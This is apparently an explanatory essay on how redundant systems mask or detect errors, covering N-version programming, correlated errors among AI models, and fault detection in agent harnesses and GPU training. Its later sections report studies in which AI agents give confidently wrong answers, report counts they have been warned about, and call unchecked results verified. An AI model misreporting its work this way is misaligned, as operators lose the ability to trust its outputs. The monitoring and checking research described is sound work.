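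People also turn reporting off. In June 1999 the US National Archives lost about 43,000 e-mails, and investigators could not work out why, because staff had disabled the audit logs to make the system faster. There were no backups either, because the contractor responsible for making them had never done so and nobody had checked.

Operators can test whether masked errors are reported by causing one deliberately and checking that the report arrives. For example, a harness that votes among three models could replace one model's answer with a wrong one in a daily test request. It would then raise an alarm if the log did not show a disagreement. This tests the voter, the log and the alert together, without affecting any customer.

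Suppliers may have reasons not to report errors. Butler Lampson, one of the designers of MAXC and the Alto, suggested that this helps explain why personal computers often lacked memory checks. Customers blame the hardware maker when a check reports an error, but they usually blame the software when an undetected error causes occasional odd behaviour. Companies that sell AI agents may face a similar temptation, since a product that reports its retries and split votes can look less reliable than a competitor that hides them. A buyer can reduce the temptation by making every supplier's contract require these counts.

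Reporting every masked error still leaves out errors that the system never detects. If all the copies give the same wrong answer, the log shows a unanimous vote, just as it does when they all give the right one.

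## Whether redundant components fail independently

A majority vote masks fewer errors the more often the voters make the same mistake on the same case. Suppose three sensors, programs or AI models each err in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.7% of cases (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from cases where all three channels make the same error. In the other 98% of cases, each channel errs independently about 3.1% of the time, which makes the majority wrong in another 0.3% of all cases. The total is about 2.3%, three times the rate if all errors were independent. Adding more channels barely helps, because even a hundred would be wrong in the 2% of cases where they all make the same error.

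Those shared cases raise no alarm. These channels disagree in about 9% of cases and independent ones in about 14%, so an engineer who compared only the disagreement logs would probably choose the worse system because its log looks healthier.

If errors were independent, voting would lower the error rate by 4.3 percentage points. With the shared cases, it lowers the rate by 2.7 points, or 64% of the gain possible with independent errors.

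### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers were already relying on separately written programs in the 1980s. For example, the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two such programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that voting among the versions would allow each one to be less reliable, and someone suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

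Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, which meant checking 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

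The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching.

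Some of these faults were ordinary geometry mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed only 37 times, but the first program also failed on every one of those inputs.

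Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before testing. In their own experiment at UCLA, six programs in six languages had 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults, and different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The best evidence in their favour came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, which also found that the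 programs did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

Mark Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure of the whole system whenever a majority of versions failed, even if the versions failed in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output has also failed. That is right for a system that must keep running, but Joseph's objection matters for a system with a safe state. In such a system, versions that fail differently will disagree, and the disagreement can trigger a stop, so only matching errors go undetected.

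### Why separately written programs fail together

Shared training or shared textbooks could explain these results, but programs can fail together even without such influences. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If P is the average of θ over all inputs, one program fails with probability P. Two separately written programs both fail with probability

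P² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies between inputs. Independence would give P² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 40% chance of failing on any one of them, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.4% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0016% of inputs, but they do so on 0.16%, a hundred times as often. A majority vote of three programs fails on 0.35%, hardly better than a single program. If the chance of failing on a hard input were 60%, voting would raise the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.65%.

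Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions that different methods produce. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and its own average failure probability, P_A or P_B. One version from each method then fail together with probability

P_A P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. In the example above, if the hard 1% for one method did not overlap with the hard 1% for the other, the two versions would never fail together. Littlewood reached a similar result for redundant components in general in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. *Forced diversity* means requiring different methods instead of hoping that separate teams will choose different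 ones. In theory, it can make versions fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

This result is more optimistic than Eckhardt and Lee's, but designers still have to test to find out which methods have different hard inputs.

### Programs that AI agents write

AI coding agents have made it easy to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. When run on a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

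Changing the language or the agent system often did not change which inputs a program failed on. The 21 programs with at least one failure form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like an error in geometry.

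They then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three. Neither they nor Knight and Leveson report how much of the possible gain voting achieved, but it follows from the published counts:

| Failures per million inputs | Student programs | AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Average vote of three if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
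| Share of the possible gain | 95% | 66% |

The share of the possible gain can be high even when failures are far from independent. Votes among the student programs achieved 95% of the possible gain but still failed 34 times as often as independence predicts. For the AI-written programs, that ratio is over 400. The share is the more relevant measure for a company that wants fewer faulty invoices, but an aircraft designer who has assumed independence in a safety calculation should look at the ratio.

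Even 66% overstates how well the AI-written programs masked each other's failures. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and voting inflates the reduction because two good programs can easily outvote one bad one. Without that program, the average program fails 173 times and the average vote of three fails between 112 and 140 times, so voting removes only 19% to 35% of failures. The students' programs included a similar outlier, but without it voting would still have removed at least 88%. On this problem, the AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students' but shared far more of their failures. The choice of problem and the single run of each configuration limit how far the comparison generalises.

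*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports an experiment in which twelve models each wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The gain was 43% of the possible gain with three programs and 44% with five.

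When all the versions came from the same model, the share fell to 27% with three versions and 24% with five. Comparing programs by which tests they failed can also overstate their diversity. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault.

The study excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the models and did not include the largest models. Contest problems are unusually well specified. The researchers regard these problems as a best case for independence, because real projects add ambiguous requirements that can mislead every version at once.

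### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in his 1997 article "N-Version Design Versus One Good Version" that several versions can be a better use of money than one, even if they do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's data support this. The average vote of three programs failed 19 times less often than the average program. To match that, a team that spent the same money on a single program would have to make it 19 times more reliable than average. Six of the 27 programs never failed, but the screening tests could not have identified them because all 27 had passed.

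Hatton's argument holds only if the advantage of voting keeps growing as programs improve. That advantage may shrink instead if better programmers remove the easy faults first and leave the hard ones that everybody shares. Consistent with this, the AI-written programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but voting cut their failures by a factor of 3, compared with 19 for the students' programs.

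Ron and colleagues see their result as confirming Hatton's claim, but they compare the vote with an average program, and a buyer could also look for the best one. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening ran without failure, so no vote could have improved on them. In *A Systematic Methodology*, the most reliable pairing of models scored 0.97, while the best model alone scored 0.98. As with the ensemble that listed chemical hazards, voting is therefore most useful when the buyer cannot yet tell which model is best.

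### Models that answer the same questions

Many AI systems vote on answers instead of programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set, with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

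Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question would be counted as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also compared how 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of CVs and job descriptions, and again the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

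This can be reconciled with *A Systematic Methodology*, in which stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, because the two studies measured different things. The programming study measured whether two programs failed on the same tests, and Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Stronger models may well fail together less often and still give matching answers when they do. A voter would then make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be silent.

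Shared errors also bias models that judge other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 on its own. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

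A majority vote of the 15 models was much more accurate than a model picked at random, which would average 0.746. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for anyone who already knows which model is best. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of questions, so the vote achieved roughly 41% of the possible gain over the average model.

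The paper also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, so the figure is almost no evidence of what the models know.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Of the ten hardest, two depended on a government resolution missing from the prompt, one depended on a court ruling probably too recent for the models' training data, and one contained a mistake. No choice of models could have made the errors on such questions independent, and the same is true when an office gives five models the same incomplete file.

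### Setting the voting rule

A designer who knows that the voters share errors can change the voting rule as well as the voters. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking claims against evidence and reviewing code. They collected 174,384 votes and estimated how strongly the models' judgements moved together. Their measure, *latent correlation*, treats each model as giving every item a hidden score and approving it if the score passes a cutoff. It is 0 if two models' scores are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

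Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, so voting among them achieved almost nothing. Open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, if each voter is right with probability p and every pair has latent correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of voters leaves the majority wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 14%, compared with 20% for one model.

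*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many independent voters a correlated committee is equivalent to. If the ordinary correlation between votes is γ, the vote share of n voters is as steady as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At γ = 0.1, even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten. This formula measures the steadiness of the vote share, not the error rate. Aksu also proves that adding voters drives the majority's error rate toward zero unless shared causes sometimes make most of the voters wrong. If shared causes only make every voter a little less accurate, more voters still help.

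The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving a bad item is very harmful, the committee should require more approvals. Unanimity looks very safe if errors are independent, because five reviewers who each wrongly approve a quarter of bad items would all approve a given bad item only about 0.1% of the time. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, they would do so 25% of the time.

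Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested different thresholds on the other half. They scored each rule by its average loss, which combines wrongly rejected good items and wrongly approved bad ones, weighted by how serious each error is. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit these weights, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from suiting the threshold to the weights, although taking the correlations into account changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

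### What to vary and what to measure

Using different models is the best-supported kind of diversity for AI systems. In *A Systematic Methodology*, with three versions, mixing models raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 27% to 44%. Mixing programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts only from 41% to 44%, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

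The gain also depends on which models are combined. Groups drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five, the best result of any pairing. Some pairings of weak models gained almost nothing. Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable substitute for testing whether they fail independently. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement on errors between models from the same company, but Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after controlling for model ability and task. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also made by Anthropic.

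Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests going further and combining different kinds of methods, such as a language model that reads an invoice and a program that checks the total against the order database. The two would probably have difficulty with different cases. None of these AI studies tested such a combination, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

The most direct test of a particular system is to run its channels on the same representative cases, with known right answers. The designer should record which channels were wrong on each case and whether their wrong answers matched, then compare the vote with the best single channel on cases that weren't used to choose either. In the three-channel example, 1,000 labelled cases would be enough. If the channels failed independently, the designer would expect about 7 wrong majorities and probably no case in which all three channels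 were wrong. With the shared cause, there would be about 23 wrong majorities, and all three channels would be wrong in about 20 cases.

The sample needs enough unusual cases, because failures tend to overlap more on them. *A Systematic Methodology* found that shared failures exceeded what independence predicts by an average of 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on extreme ones, such as the largest values a problem allowed. The designer also has to repeat the measurement when a provider updates a model or the work changes.

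Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that this kind of test stops being practical when failures must be extremely rare. Suppose two channels each fail on one case in 10,000. If they fail independently, they will fail together on one case in 100 million. If a test of 10 million cases finds no joint failure, the designer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10 million, which is 30 times the rate expected under independence.

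## Whether an AI system's errors can be detected as they happen

Tests with known answers can show how often a system errs, but operators do not have the correct answers while the system is working. Reporting an error, stopping because of it and switching to a backup all depend on detecting it with the information available at the time.

Useful detection takes three steps. Evidence of the error has to exist, such as an error message or two numbers that should agree but do not. A person, a program or the model itself has to notice the evidence. Then someone or something has to act on it, for example by withholding the answer. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the previous step has succeeded, the system handles about half of its errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Experiments with AI agents show that any of the three steps can be the weak one.

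### Tools that return incomplete data

Kaynar and colleagues tested what agents do when their tools fail. The agents worked with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line on 30 tasks, each with several steps. In each run, a fault injector targeted one chosen tool call with one of nine faults. Some faults could pass, such as a timeout that cleared on half of all retries, and others lasted, such as denied access. Every task had a planned alternative route to the answer, so an agent could often still succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known right one, over 2,100 runs:

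| Agent's model | Confidently wrong | Correct | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Kaynar and colleagues call the confidently wrong answers fabrications, although many of them come from ordinary arithmetic on bad data. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs in which a tool was set to return partial data, but in only 15.3% of runs with denied access. The 38.3% figure is probably too low for data that really were incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it had nothing to cut or change. A separate comparison kept the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents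 fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

Partial data are so harmful because they can look complete. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 had received half a table, with no error message and nothing inconsistent in the response. The harness could probably have detected the missing rows with one more request, by getting the table's row count from the source and comparing it with the number of rows received. Without that count, neither the agent nor a reviewer who read the whole run would have had much evidence of the error.

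An instruction to be honest cannot replace that evidence. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data fabrication rose from 38% to 40%. Reasoning before acting helped more. Without it, fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and to 52% with partial data, so agents that reason first do sometimes notice when a result looks incomplete.

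Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor around Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the main figures in the answer appear in any tool's output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. The language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version simply asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated, and it rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

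The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, a modest gain for an average of 6.4 extra calls to a stronger model per run. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never intervened, because it responds only to visible errors. Recalculating the total does not help either, because $32,000 is correct for the rows the agent received.

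### Making the evidence

Some APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another) ignore parts of a request that they do not recognise and answer the rest without reporting an error. A harness can look for evidence of an error by sending the same tool further requests whose answers must be consistent with each other. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi built a system called SilentGuard that does this (*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, 2026).

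Suppose an agent queries a catalogue of medical samples for the number of tumour samples that passed quality control. The catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed and 30 did not. SilentGuard sends two more queries, one for the number that did not pass and one for the total. The samples that meet a condition and those that do not must add up to the total, as they do here (90 + 30 = 120).

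If the API ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 for all three requests. Since 120 + 120 does not equal 120, the harness can detect that the API did not process the request as sent, even without having the correct answer, 90. SilentGuard repeats this test for each condition, so a request with three conditions needs six extra queries.

Public research APIs often return normal-looking but wrong results when a request contains a mistake. Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes to 15 of these APIs, and 11 did this at least once. When a filter had the wrong name, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number.

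### Evidence that nobody acts on

Dip and colleagues also tested the three steps separately. Seven open-weight models answered counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records whose API had one of six silent faults. The fault repeated on every call, so a simple retry could not help. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong:

| Response to a suspect result | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
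| None | 74.0% |
| A judge model blocks it, without seeing the extra queries | 70.8% |
| A judge model advises the agent, after seeing the extra queries | 71.2% |
| A judge model blocks it, after seeing the extra queries | 6.1% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The harness warns the agent, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard withholds the result | 1.7% |

Blocking had almost no effect when the judge had no evidence. Giving the judge evidence also had almost no effect if the judge could only advise the agent. The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged.

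After a warning from an earlier version of the check, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents had not simply overlooked the problem. That they answered anyway fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training favours guessing over abstaining. Allowing the agents to abstain helped a lot on average but was unreliable, since the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

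More capable models also reported the bad counts. Without a guard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 89.4% of faulted runs, more often than any of the seven open models. A warning cut Sol's rate to 11.3%, but it cut GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. The harness with warnings lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%. With SilentGuard, each of the three models was wrong in at most 1.4% of faulted runs, and their accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

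Agents also disregard evidence of errors in runs where nobody staged the failure. Of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 68 (72%) contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), the evidence was available to an agent but none acted on it. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of the 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

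These percentages are rough because Anthropic's Claude annotated each run and no human repeated the work. Wang and colleagues could compare Claude's starting point for the error with the decisive mistake people had marked in 88 of the runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. Claude also had the information that every run had failed, and contrary evidence is easier to recognise with hindsight.

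Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the underlying error. Because the sample contains only failures, the lack of full corrections is weak evidence about agents in general. One system could detect that its agents were repeating themselves and would then make a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

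### When to block and when to warn

Even if enforcement works much better than advice, a harness that blocked every result flagged by the judge in Dip and colleagues' experiment would mostly stop good work when faults are rare. The judge also flagged 13.9% of runs with no fault. If one run in 100 has a fault, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 correct flags and 138 false ones.

The count test does not have this problem as long as the API applies its filters correctly and each record either meets a condition or does not. SilentGuard therefore withholds a result that fails such an exact test twice. It also learns tests from earlier normal responses, such as whether a field contains its usual values. These tests can be wrong, so SilentGuard only warns when one fails. The exact test's assumptions can also fail, since records with missing values may meet neither a condition nor its opposite, and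 a live database can change between two queries.

Withholding results also leaves questions unanswered. In 95.8% of runs with faults, SilentGuard's agents said that the count could not be determined, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. They did as well as before on tasks without a fault.

Whether SilentGuard is worth using depends on how common faults are. At a fault rate of 25%, an unguarded agent answers 90% of questions, and 24.6% of its answers are wrong. With SilentGuard, it answers 67%, and 3.3% of its answers are wrong. For every 100 questions, the guard prevents about 20 wrong answers but also blocks three or four right ones. The benefit outweighs the loss even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

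The trade-off is worse for faults that the count test was not designed to catch. Suppose the catalogue also has 10 tumour samples marked "pass-provisional", and the API counts every label that begins with "pass". It reports 100 samples that passed and 20 that did not, which add up to 120, so the test detects no error, although the right answer is still 90. After finalising their design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 tasks. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but right answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

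Another version of the harness applied masking to the same faults. When the count test failed, it recounted by a different route and passed on the new number. It returned 79 right answers and 102 wrong ones, while SilentGuard returned 41 right and 53 wrong. The masking version had labelled 49 of its wrong answers as verified repairs. Automatic repair can therefore turn a detected error into a silent one.

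Agents can recover more often if the harness catches the mistake before sending the request. On nine of the public APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Agents without a guard answered correctly 3.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% when the harness rejected any filter not in the API's published list. The rejection gave them an explicit error and, for some APIs, the right name.

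### Answers that look like successes

In many agent systems, probably only a small share of failures raise an alarm. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 systems of cooperating agents and classified about 75% of the failures as silent. The rest were explicit failures, such as empty answers, crashes and timeouts.

A failure was "silent" if the software raised no error, even if a reader could have noticed the problem. Missing or vague output, much of which a user might notice at once, made up 48% of all failures. Wrong facts or names, which are harder to spot, made up 28%. An AI model sorted the failures by type, but other models given the same answers often disagreed about the type. The systems ran on small or older models, so the proportions may have changed.

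Some models' failures are easier to detect than others'. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain. An empty answer is also a failure, but a harness can detect it with one line of code and send the question elsewhere.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to the firm's "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index". The firm's October report, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1", gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4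 Argon.

For every 100 of these questions that GPT-6.2 Astra fails to answer correctly, the next part of the system receives 59 wrong answers and 41 visible refusals. With Gemini 4 Argon, it receives 4 wrong answers and 96 refusals. Failures are common on this test. Even Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in one set of the firm's 2026 standings, answered only 67% of the questions correctly.

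A model can achieve a low rate by refusing to answer nearly every question, so a low rate alone does not make it useful. The very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in those standings, 1%. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 5 correctly and has a rate of 1% gives about one wrong answer and refuses 94 times, while a model that answers 60 correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers. Which model is better again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

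### Chips that calculate wrongly

Hardware can also cause errors. In *silent data corruption*, a processor produces a wrong result without any sign of a fault. This is rare on any one chip, but it is more likely during the training of a large language model, which can keep thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) busy for months. Silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). That figure excludes corruption that did not interrupt training.

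*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looked for silent errors in training at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure in training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, close to Google's experience of one every week or two. The true rate may be higher, because the system sampled some calculations instead of checking them all.

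Neural networks mask many of these errors. Each value is typically a sum of thousands of products, so a small error in one product hardly changes it. Some networks then turn every negative value into zero, so an error that changes −3 to −2.5 disappears. Other steps rescale a whole set of values, which can shrink an unusually large one. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The training loss, the usual measure of a model's errors during training, at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

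The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping the last bit of 1.0 gives about 1.008. Flipping the top bit of its exponent gives infinity, which can spread through later calculations and ruin the training run. The damage also depends on the state of the training. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* found that, on real faulty hardware, less stable training was harmed more.

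The network masks errors by tolerating them, but nothing reports that they occurred. Training continues normally while the defective GPU stays in service, and Zheng and colleagues found that such GPUs usually make more errors over time. The defective GPUs' memory-error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as those of healthy ones. When an error did cause a crash or a jump in the loss, engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug.

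Testing GPUs before use is not enough to catch all faults. In Zheng and colleagues' experience, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, and about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the GPUs entered service. The manufacturer's tests found only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. This result somewhat understates the tests' performance, because all eight machines had already passed a screening that removed the cases that were easier to detect. Restarting can also hide a fault. One faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the corruption returned a month later.

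Fortunately, most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap check. Suppose a GPU multiplies these two matrices:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)

Row sums can reveal errors in a GPU's matrix multiplication. If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which sum to 41 and 93. These sums can also be calculated without the full product. The rows of B sum to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of its result would sum to 97, which doesn't match 93. For large matrices, this check takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full multiplication.

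The two sums rarely agree exactly, because low-precision numbers involve rounding. Lei and colleagues therefore calculate the sums at higher precision. If a difference looks suspicious, their system repeats part of the calculation when the GPU is idle and compares the results bit by bit. Training already calculates some values twice to save memory, so they also check that both results match. This second method found 12 of the 18 incidents. All the checks together slowed training by 0.86%, far less than running everything twice would.

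Detecting an error during training is useful because training can return to an earlier point. Lei and colleagues remove the faulty GPU and restart from the last saved copy of the model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that repeating only the latest training step was effective in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

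When a finished model answers users' questions, there is no training loss to monitor, and a corrupted answer may look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Checksums can also protect these calculations, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) notes that researchers had already used them for this purpose. However, checksums only verify the chip's arithmetic, so they cannot detect an error the model has learned, such as a wrong date.

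### Which errors have a cheap check

A check is cheap when confirming an answer takes much less work than producing it, or when the answer must agree with something that is easy to obtain:

| Error | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error or never answers | Status code or time limit | An action that succeeded before the error |
| A request uses a filter that does not exist | The API's published list of filters | A real filter with a badly written value |
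| The API ignores a filter | Counts that must add up | A filter that the API misreads consistently |
| A table arrives incomplete | Row count from the source | A count with the same fault |
| The agent adds up figures wrongly | Recalculation in code | Missing or wrong rows |
| A chip multiplies matrices wrongly | Checksum | Errors in other operations |
| A model misremembers a fact | Search in a trusted source, if there is one | Facts that the source lacks or has wrong |
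| A summary, plan or judgement is poor | Usually none | |

Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 84 operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allowed an exact check. These included all 43 searches and lists, but only 5 of the 16 requests for a single record by its identifier. A list of tumour samples can be compared with other lists, but there is usually nothing to check one patient's age against. These APIs were well documented, so the share of operations that allow an exact check is probably lower for the tools that many companies build for themselves.

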